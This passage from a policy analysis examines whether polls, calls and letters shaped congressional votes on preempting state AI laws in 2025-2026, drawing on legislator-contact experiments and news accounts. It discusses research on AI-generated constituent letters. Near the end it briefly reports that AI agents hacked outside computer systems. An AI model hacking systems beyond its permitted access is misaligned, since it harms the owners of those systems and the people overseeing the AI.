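For House offices, a better comparison is David Price's figure of about 1,600 calls, emails and letters on policy per week. Price, a North Carolina Democrat, served in the House until 2023. On the higher reading, a House office got 140 messages about AI preemption out of roughly 3,200 on policy over the two weeks, or a little over 4%. That would make AI a noticeable subject, but probably not one of the top three.

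ControlAI's campaign produced far fewer messages per office. Even if all 160,000 messages had gone to Congress, each office would have received about 300 over 14 months, or about 21 a month. An office that lists its top five issues each week would probably never have listed superintelligence.

### What the experiments found

Even a few emails can matter, at least in state legislatures. In an experiment published in 2009, political scientist Daniel Bergan randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would receive emails from supporters of a bill. Those legislators received an average of about three emails, and they were about 20 percentage points more likely to support what the emails asked for than legislators who received none.

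*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports a second experiment, which tested phone calls to legislators in Michigan. In 2011 a coalition wanted the state to require public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm immediately connected anyone who agreed to the legislator's office. The researchers randomly assigned some legislators to a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls and others to none.

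Legislators assigned to get calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls had no detectable additional effect. In an article about the experiment, Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear so little from constituents on most issues that a few calls are enough. The effect did not differ detectably by party or by how competitive the district was.

Members of Congress represent far more people than state legislators do. A Michigan state House district has about 90,000 residents, and a congressional district about 760,000. If the effect depends on calls or emails per resident, 22 calls in Michigan are equivalent to around 180 to a member of the US House. New Hampshire's legislators represent only about 3,000 people each, so three emails there are equivalent to around 750. Demand Progress's campaign averaged at most 140 per House office, which is nearly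 enough to match the Michigan figure but far below the New Hampshire one.

That conversion is crude because nobody has shown that influence scales with population. Each experiment also covered only one bill. Bergan warns that bullying was a fairly obscure issue on which the parties had not taken clear sides, and expects contact to matter less on more publicized and polarizing issues.

AI preemption fell between the Michigan bill and abortion or gun control. Most voters knew little about the moratorium in June and Republicans were divided, which made it more like the Michigan bill. But it was also part of Trump's main legislative package, and in November he publicly endorsed adding preemption to the defense bill. His support gave Republican members a strong reason to ignore a few dozen calls, although party leaders' interest also gave undecided Republicans a reason to look for constituent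 support to justify their votes.

*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four experiments in two state legislatures, in which contact from professional lobbyists had no detectable effect on legislators' positions. Constituents may have an advantage over lobbyists because they can vote against the legislator. But the experiments involved three lobbyists and only one or two meetings with each legislator, while lobbyists generally say their influence comes from long relationships.

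### Personal messages and form messages

Congressional staff consistently say that personal contact counts for more. In a 2010 Congressional Management Foundation survey, 97% of staff said a visit from a constituent would have "some" or "a lot" of influence on an undecided lawmaker, compared with 99% in 2004. In another survey of staff, 70% said fewer than 50 personalized messages would be enough for their office to consider doing what the writers asked.

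Staff have an obvious reason to say that they listen to voters, and figures of 97% and 99% are too high to distinguish a powerful method from a weak one. "Consider" is also a low bar. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* reports that staff find correspondence of little value for policy decisions and mostly use it to monitor opinion. The two accounts can be reconciled because the surveys asked about undecided members, and few members are undecided on most votes.

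Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues' letter experiment tested wording and volume more directly by randomly varying the number of letters (2, 20 or 200) and whether their wording was similar or different. Staff rated on a four-point scale how likely they were to mention the letters to the member and how much weight they would give them.

| Change in the letters | Likelihood of mentioning them to the member | Weight in staff advice |
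|---|---|---|
| From 2 letters to 20 | +0.92 | +0.55 |
| From 20 letters to 200 | +0.44 | +0.15, could be chance |
| Similar wording instead of different wording | −0.49 | −0.46 |

Going from 20 letters to 200 raised attention about as much as similar wording lowered it. By these estimates, an organizer would do about as well with 20 people who write their own letters as with 200 who send nearly the same one. The true tradeoff could be quite different, because the sample was small and the gain from 20 to 200 is uncertain (its standard error is 0.23). But the experiment avoids the main problem with the surveys, because no one had to say outright that they ignored form letters.

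### The objection that groups manufacture contact

A member of Congress who dislikes a campaign can say that its messages came from an advocacy group and not from constituents. A member could say this about every AI campaign described here, because a group recruited the senders and usually supplied the text.

Legislators have a good economic reason to discount such mail. Writing 10,000 letters used to take far more work than writing 100, so a large pile was evidence of strong feeling. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* points out that producing 10,000 emails now takes about as much work as producing 100. The number of emails therefore mostly reflects the size of a group's mailing list.

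The Michigan calls appear to have changed votes even though a coalition paid a firm to find the callers, tell them about the bill and put them through. The callers were real constituents who agreed to spend a few minutes talking to their legislator's office, so the office learned something true about them. Staff discount contact that takes the sender no effort, and an organized campaign can ask people to do more than that.

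AI makes mass-produced letters harder to detect, because a language model can write thousands that all look different. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million public comments on internet rules. The copying was easy to spot because only 6% were unique, and seven comments, each submitted many times, made up 38% of the total.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators could tell AI-written emails from those written by people, in an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 they had students write letters for and against positions on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing, and used those letters to train GPT-3, an early language model, to write more. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by students and some by the model,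 and counted the replies.

The reply rate for the model's letters was only two percentage points lower. The rates were almost the same on guns and health care, but the model's was about four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Legislators who noticed something wrong mentioned missing local details, and one spotted a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father.

The result is a little less alarming than it sounds, because the students' letters didn't come from real constituents with concerns about the bill either. The experiment compared two kinds of invented letter, so it doesn't show that a model can match a genuine letter from someone who describes what happened at a particular school in the district. Replies are also a poor measure of influence, since offices send stock replies to people whose requests they don't intend to follow. But language models have improved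 greatly since 2020, and mistakes like Rebecca Johnson's are now much less likely to reveal that a model wrote a letter.

Ward told the December hearing that citizens and advocacy groups were already using AI to reach and influence Congress. Noveck recommended that Congress use it too, to remove duplicate messages and group the rest by theme. If offices do that, a thousand copies of a form email would become one entry with a count, which is roughly how staff treat them now. A letter with a new fact or argument could benefit, because software may flag it when an intern with 300 other messages to log would miss it.

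A campaign can let supporters use AI to fix grammar or translate a letter without misleading anyone. But generating different letters for people who have said nothing different disguises a form letter as a personal one. An office that finds out has a reason to distrust every other message from that campaign, including the honest ones. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators who lose faith in their mail to rely more on district polls and town meetings, so mass-produced AI letters may make a good local poll more valuable.

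### Contact that adds to a poll

Phone calls probably add the most for the effort when a vote is close. They have the best experimental support, an office can log them the same day, and each caller has to speak to someone or leave a message. Calls can also keep up with a bill that keeps changing. When Cruz and Blackburn released their new version of the moratorium, callers could ask about it the next morning, while a letter written the week before would have argued against the old text.

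Personal letters and emails can describe what the bill would do to someone, which call tallies and polls don't. Noveck makes a similar point about public consultations, that asking people how a provision would affect their community gives officials information they can use, while asking what they think yields general sentiment. A parent could describe a child's experience with a chatbot and name the state law that the moratorium would have stopped the state from enforcing. A poll could then show whether many other people in the state agree.

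Visits are the best way to deliver the poll. Offices generally want two to four weeks' notice for a meeting, so anyone who first asked for one after Scalise's remarks on 17 November was likely to be too late. A group that expects a bill to return should book its meetings before the text is written. In one survey, 94% of staff found it helpful when visitors left a one- or two-page summary. The visitors should live in the member's state or district.

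Form emails and petitions add less, but they can get an issue onto an office's weekly mail report and give a group a list of people to ask later to call or visit. A petition is much more useful when the group sorts the signatures by state or district and gives each office its own count. An office learns more about its constituents from "1,400 people in your state signed this" than from "60,000 Americans", which is mainly material for a press release. The group should also report people and messages separately, so that nobody mistakes one person's three emails for three people.

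Neblo proposes combining a poll's random sample with direct contact. His institute runs what it calls deliberative town halls, in which a random sample of constituents is invited to meet online with their member. In the earliest series, participants submitted more than 1,400 questions and comments, and the organizers removed none for abuse. Neblo says members have gained trust every time, though his institute has an interest in the events' success. A member who hears a random group of constituents ask about AI can't easily attribute their questions to an advocacy group's mailing list, provided the organizers didn't choose the subject to suit a sponsor.

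## Judging whether polls and constituent contact changed votes

A group can publish a poll, flood a senator's office with calls and win the vote even if neither the poll nor the calls made any difference. Preemption failed twice in Congress in 2025, and everyone who had campaigned against it had a reason to claim some of the credit.

If polls or calls influenced members, some members should have cited them as reasons, taken a position soon after a poll came out, or changed position during a wave of calls. Members whose offices heard from more constituents should also have shifted more than similar members whose offices heard from fewer. If polls and calls had no effect, members' positions should follow from what they already cared about, such as a law in their own state, and any changes should follow new bill text, a deal, or a decision by party leaders.

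Whether a senator cites a poll is weak evidence of whether it changed their vote. A senator can cite a poll to defend a decision made for other reasons, and a senator who was swayed by one may prefer to talk about principle. The timing of a switch is useful evidence only when little else is going on, which is rare in the week before a big vote. The best test is to compare offices that received more contact with offices that received less, as the New Hampshire and Michigan experiments did. Outsiders can't do this for the Common Sense Media and Demand Progress petitions because both groups published only national totals.

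### How the moratorium lost its majority

Before the vote, Cruz had tied the moratorium to federal money to satisfy budget rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* announced that the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, had "once again" found the provision in order. Markey's promised point of order was therefore unlikely to succeed.

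Axios (2025) wrote that the change "backfired" politically. Opponents could now warn senators that their states might lose rural broadband money, an argument that had little to do with the questions in the May poll.

State officials gave Republican senators another reason to object. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led 17 Republican governors in a letter to Congress that opposed the provision but praised the rest of the bill. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Senator John Cornyn of Texas was concerned about what would happen to the AI law his state had just passed.

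Reporters' counts of Republican opponents show how close the contest was. Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025) named three on 12 June, and The Texas Tribune added a fourth, Ron Johnson, on 27 June. Striking the moratorium took 51 votes if every senator voted and the vice president didn't break a tie. The table assumes that all 47 Democrats would vote to strike it.

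| Date | Republicans against the moratorium | Votes to strike it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Blackburn, Hawley, Paul | 50 |
| 27 June | Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Johnson | 51 |
| 29 June, after the compromise | Hawley, Paul, perhaps Johnson | 49 or 50 |
| Late on 30 June | Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Collins, perhaps Johnson | 51 or 52 |
| 1 July, the vote | Everyone except Tillis | 99 |

Johnson's position is uncertain because Nguyen leaves him out of the count for the last night in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. There may have been other quiet opponents. After the vote, Common Sense Media thanked two more Republicans, Roger Marshall of Kansas and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, but didn't say when they had decided.

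On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn agreed to Cruz's five-year version, with its exemptions for child safety and artists. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she agreed partly to improve the chances of her Kids Online Safety Act, which had to get through Cruz's committee. That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not protect the laws she cared about. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday.

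Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, phoned Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, at eight on Monday morning and asked for the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*. Davis, Bannon and their guests spent hours urging listeners to phone their senators about what they called "AI amnesty". Bannon says he also phoned Blackburn, promised that his audience would support her and told her she didn't have to compromise.

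Other groups were pressing senators at the same time. The Coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) that wrote to Senate leaders that day included the Music Artists Coalition, the Society of Composers & Lyricists, and dozens of child-safety groups. The ACLU (2025) told senators it would count the vote in its published ratings of members.

Bannon announced at about 6 p.m. that Blackburn had left the deal. She confirmed it at 8 p.m. An hour later, she filed her own amendment to strike the moratorium, with Maria Cantwell as cosponsor. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on.

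### Why 99 senators voted against it

The final tally is poor evidence of how many senators opposed the moratorium before it was clear it would fail. Both sides said afterwards that it had nearly survived. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Common Sense Media said the moratorium had looked "just hours earlier" like it might survive.

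According to Axios (2025), Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would have left no tally or record of individual positions, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote.

Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst at the Abundance Institute think tank, gives the most specific explanation of the vote count. *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB* quotes him as saying that Republican leaders wanted a 100–0 vote to reunite their senators before the vote on the whole bill, and to signal that this "wasn't the real count". Nguyen says Republicans waited all night for Trump to endorse the moratorium and gave up when he didn't. The two explanations are compatible. In both, about 48 Republicans joined the winning side because the fight was over, and neither explanation depends on what voters thought.

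Even Tillis's vote is hard to interpret. *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB* says he was voting against every amendment on principle, while Chilson says only that Tillis hadn't been much involved.

Party leaders had another reason to drop the provision quickly. Marjorie Taylor Greene had said on 3 June that she would vote against the package if it came back to the House with the moratorium in it. The House had passed the original by one vote, so if everyone else voted the same way again, her switch alone would have defeated the package. Greene said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill when she voted for it.

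An advocate who tells a member of Congress that "99 senators opposed preemption" is claiming too much. It would be safer to say that supporters of the moratorium couldn't hold 50 votes for it.

### Whether voters had anything to do with it

Blackburn, Hawley and Paul had all come out against the moratorium within two weeks of Common Sense Media's poll, but the timing is weak evidence that the poll moved them. The House had sent the bill to the Senate only a week before the poll came out, so they would have been taking positions around then anyway. Hawley and Paul were longstanding critics of large technology companies, and Blackburn represents Tennessee, which has the ELVIS Act, so one could have predicted all three positions without knowing about the poll.

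Blackburn's reversal is even harder to attribute to polling. She went from supporting a moratorium on Sunday to trying to strike it on Monday, and the same polls were available to her on both days.

Blackburn's own explanations don't mention polls either. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that when she left the deal, she said the language was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. Six days after the vote, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), she cited 37 state attorneys general, the 17 governors and state laws on voice cloning and sexual images. She and Cantwell appeared at a press conference on 18 June with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington, and none of the four mentioned a poll in their opening remarks (Senate Commerce Committee, *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium*,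 2025). Cantwell talked about constituents who had paid a scammer posing as Kevin Costner.

Calls are a more plausible cause, because they arrived on the day Blackburn changed her mind. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home-state senators, an average of 90 per senator. If the callers were distributed like the US population, about 60 lived in Tennessee, and they contacted Blackburn's office roughly 95 times. An office would notice that many contacts in a day, particularly from conservative voters whose support she needs. But the figures come from Davis, who organized the calls, and the same people seem to have called about three times each.

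Republican staff and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the result. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute largely agreed, and his view carries some weight because he was crediting someone else. The lobbyists' view deserves less weight because blaming a podcast host is less embarrassing for them than admitting they lost the argument. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Transformer gives more credit to LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Issue One, which campaigns on technology and political reform, said it had mobilized more than 60,000 people, but these may be the same 60,000 whom Common Sense Media counted on its petition.

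Most likely, the legal analysis gave Blackburn a reason to leave the deal, and the calls and Bannon's promise of support made leaving safer. She already cared about those exemptions because of musicians and child-safety groups. The polls may have helped earlier, by giving groups the confidence to campaign or by making governors less nervous about opposing something Trump's advisers wanted, but that is a guess.

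The American Innovators Network, which supported the moratorium, told The Texas Tribune that it was also using targeted emails, calls and texts. It is impossible to say which side's contact was more effective without knowing how much reached each office.

A single vote in Congress is too small to settle the question statistically. Suppose that calls raise the chance of a favorable vote from 50% to 62%, about the effect found in Michigan. For an 80% chance of detecting that in a simple comparison at the usual 5% significance level, the number of legislators needed in each group is roughly

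7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.12² ≈ 264

The two groups together would include nearly every member of Congress. Predicting each member's position from party and past votes would reduce the number needed, but a dozen undecided senators could never be enough. An effect that size could still change the outcome of a vote like this one, which one or two people decided.

A campaign could collect better evidence than anyone did in 2025 by recording each senator's public position before the calls start, counting calls by state, and choosing at random which undecided offices to target first. It would then need to compare the positions senators take before the result is clear, because in a 99–1 vote almost all senators vote the same way.

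### The defense bill

By November, opponents of preemption could show members the July vote, which was more useful than a poll. On 20 November, three days after Scalise revealed his plan for the defense bill, Markey and Warren (2025) asked their fellow Democrats to oppose any version of the bill that included preemption. They wrote that the Senate had "overwhelmingly defeated" the same idea 99–1. They also cited governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers, but no poll.

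That threat mattered because the bill's managers needed Democratic votes. Republicans were also divided. According to The Daily Signal, Mike Rogers of Alabama, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, reportedly opposed including a moratorium in the bill. The Washington Stand reported opposition from DeSantis, Sanders and Greene, and a letter from more than 200 state legislators. Trump had given his allies an alternative, telling them to put preemption in the defense bill "or pass a separate Bill", Broadband Breakfast reported.

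Scalise barely explained his decision on 2 December to give up on including AI preemption in the defense bill. He said that the bill wasn't the best place for the provision and that leaders were looking at others "because there's still an interest", according to Insurance Journal (2025). He may have lacked the votes, or committee chairs may not have wanted an unrelated fight to delay their bill. *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, by MacKenzie, credits a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and unions. MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was part of the campaign, but the opposition from those groups was real and public.

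Polls are a poor explanation of this outcome. Demand Progress released its survey too late to influence Scalise, and the November polls from the Institute for Family Studies and TechNet had opposite results.

Trump's December executive order then pursued part of the same aim without a vote in Congress, using broadband money as leverage. Broadband Breakfast reported that states would together have about $21 billion left over after paying for their internet projects, and an earlier draft of the order would have had officials plan how to withhold it from states with too many AI rules. Senators who had worried in June about losing broadband money had stopped the moratorium, but the order put the money at risk again.

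### Child safety and extinction risk

The failed compromise happened to test which arguments mattered, because its exemptions did not cover state rules about catastrophic risks. Blackburn accepted it when she thought the exemptions worked and withdrew her support when she learned that they might not. Transformer concludes that a moratorium limited to laws about extreme risks would probably have passed.

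This is only one senator, but she was close to being the deciding vote, and other evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, whose author is mainly worried about catastrophe, says almost nobody in the debate mentioned that risk aloud. Opponents talked about children, copyright, privacy and the power of large technology companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that hostility to those companies was "the differentiating factor" (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025).

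Still, groups worried about extinction did much of the campaigning, and some of them raised that risk. The Alliance for Secure AI planned advertisements reminding conservatives that Cruz had once expressed alarm about superhuman AI "going rogue". Peyton Hornberger, who runs the group's communications, divides AI skeptics' concerns into immediate harms and long-term threats, and says in Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the current wave of state laws is about the immediate harms.

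The polls in Jay Obernolte's and Lori Trahan's districts found that a candidate who backed weakening chatbot protections would put off more voters than one who backed weakening catastrophic-risk laws. The gap was 10 points in Obernolte's district and eight in Trahan's.

### Stopping a bill and passing one

The moratorium's opponents only had to agree that it should be removed. Musicians and evangelical pastors could object to it for different reasons, and no one had to write a law that satisfied both. With all 47 Senate Democrats, they needed four Republicans. An ordinary bill to regulate AI would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the same Democrats would need 13 Republicans. The bill would then need a majority in the House and the president's signature.

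Blackburn's position shows how quickly the coalition could shrink. She did not oppose preemption in principle, and said states should keep their powers until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as the Kids Online Safety Act. A bill combining preemption with child-safety rules might win her vote but lose the support of groups that praised her in July.

*AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB* argues that people trying to pass a good bill should be open about their main reasons for it, while people trying to stop a bad one can reasonably use every objection available. A commenter replied that the July vote seems to show the opposite, that supporters pass a bill by adding things other people care about. The commenter has a point about coalitions, but a bill's supporters have to defend its text for months. If they have presented a law about catastrophic risk as child protection,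 their allies may be content with a version that protects only children.

Congress can pass narrow rules about AI. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium a few weeks later, had also led the effort to pass this law. The act dealt with a harm that voters and members could easily picture, and few people were willing to argue against it.

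### Preemption and superintelligence in 2026

Preemption returned in 2026 in the bill that Obernolte and Trahan were working on, and the argument against it had barely changed. The Tech Oversight Project said the bill's ban on state laws about developing AI models would give companies a way to attack laws protecting children from chatbots. In late May the group and more than 40 others urged Trahan to reject any deal that included state AI laws, and it was still campaigning against the bill in early June. Again, the bill's opponents were quoting polls, rather than its sponsors.

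In May 2026 Trump pulled out of signing an executive order on AI that many in Washington had expected him to sign. Fortune (2026) noted that repeated polls had found that most Republicans feared AI's effects on jobs, and that Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had just asked him to have powerful models tested before release. The next month he did issue an order, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to top models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). His withdrawal in May suggests that favorable polling isn't enough, even among a president's own voters.

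There is even less reason to think the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll moved Congress. Sanders and Casar proposed the main bill to ban superintelligence more than ten months later. By then AI agents had hacked outside computer systems, and researchers at leading companies were warning publicly that AI could kill everyone. Sanders had also opposed the moratorium before the poll. Any of these explains the bill at least as well as the poll does.

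On 9 September, Data for Progress published its favorable survey on the proposal, which gave Sanders a good opportunity to cite public opinion. In the post from that day that Common Dreams quoted, he instead cited the industry, writing that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity. Congress can learn something about the danger from someone who has quit an AI company over safety, while a poll shows only that voters are worried.

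Sanders and Casar's bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

Election results may persuade members more than polls have, because a member who doubts that anyone votes on AI will find a colleague's defeat harder to dismiss than another survey. In August 2026 William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan partly by campaigning on voters' fears about data centers, and he has since called for a pause on developing AI models. One primary isn't much evidence, though, and data centers raise local worries about land and electricity that don't apply to superintelligence.
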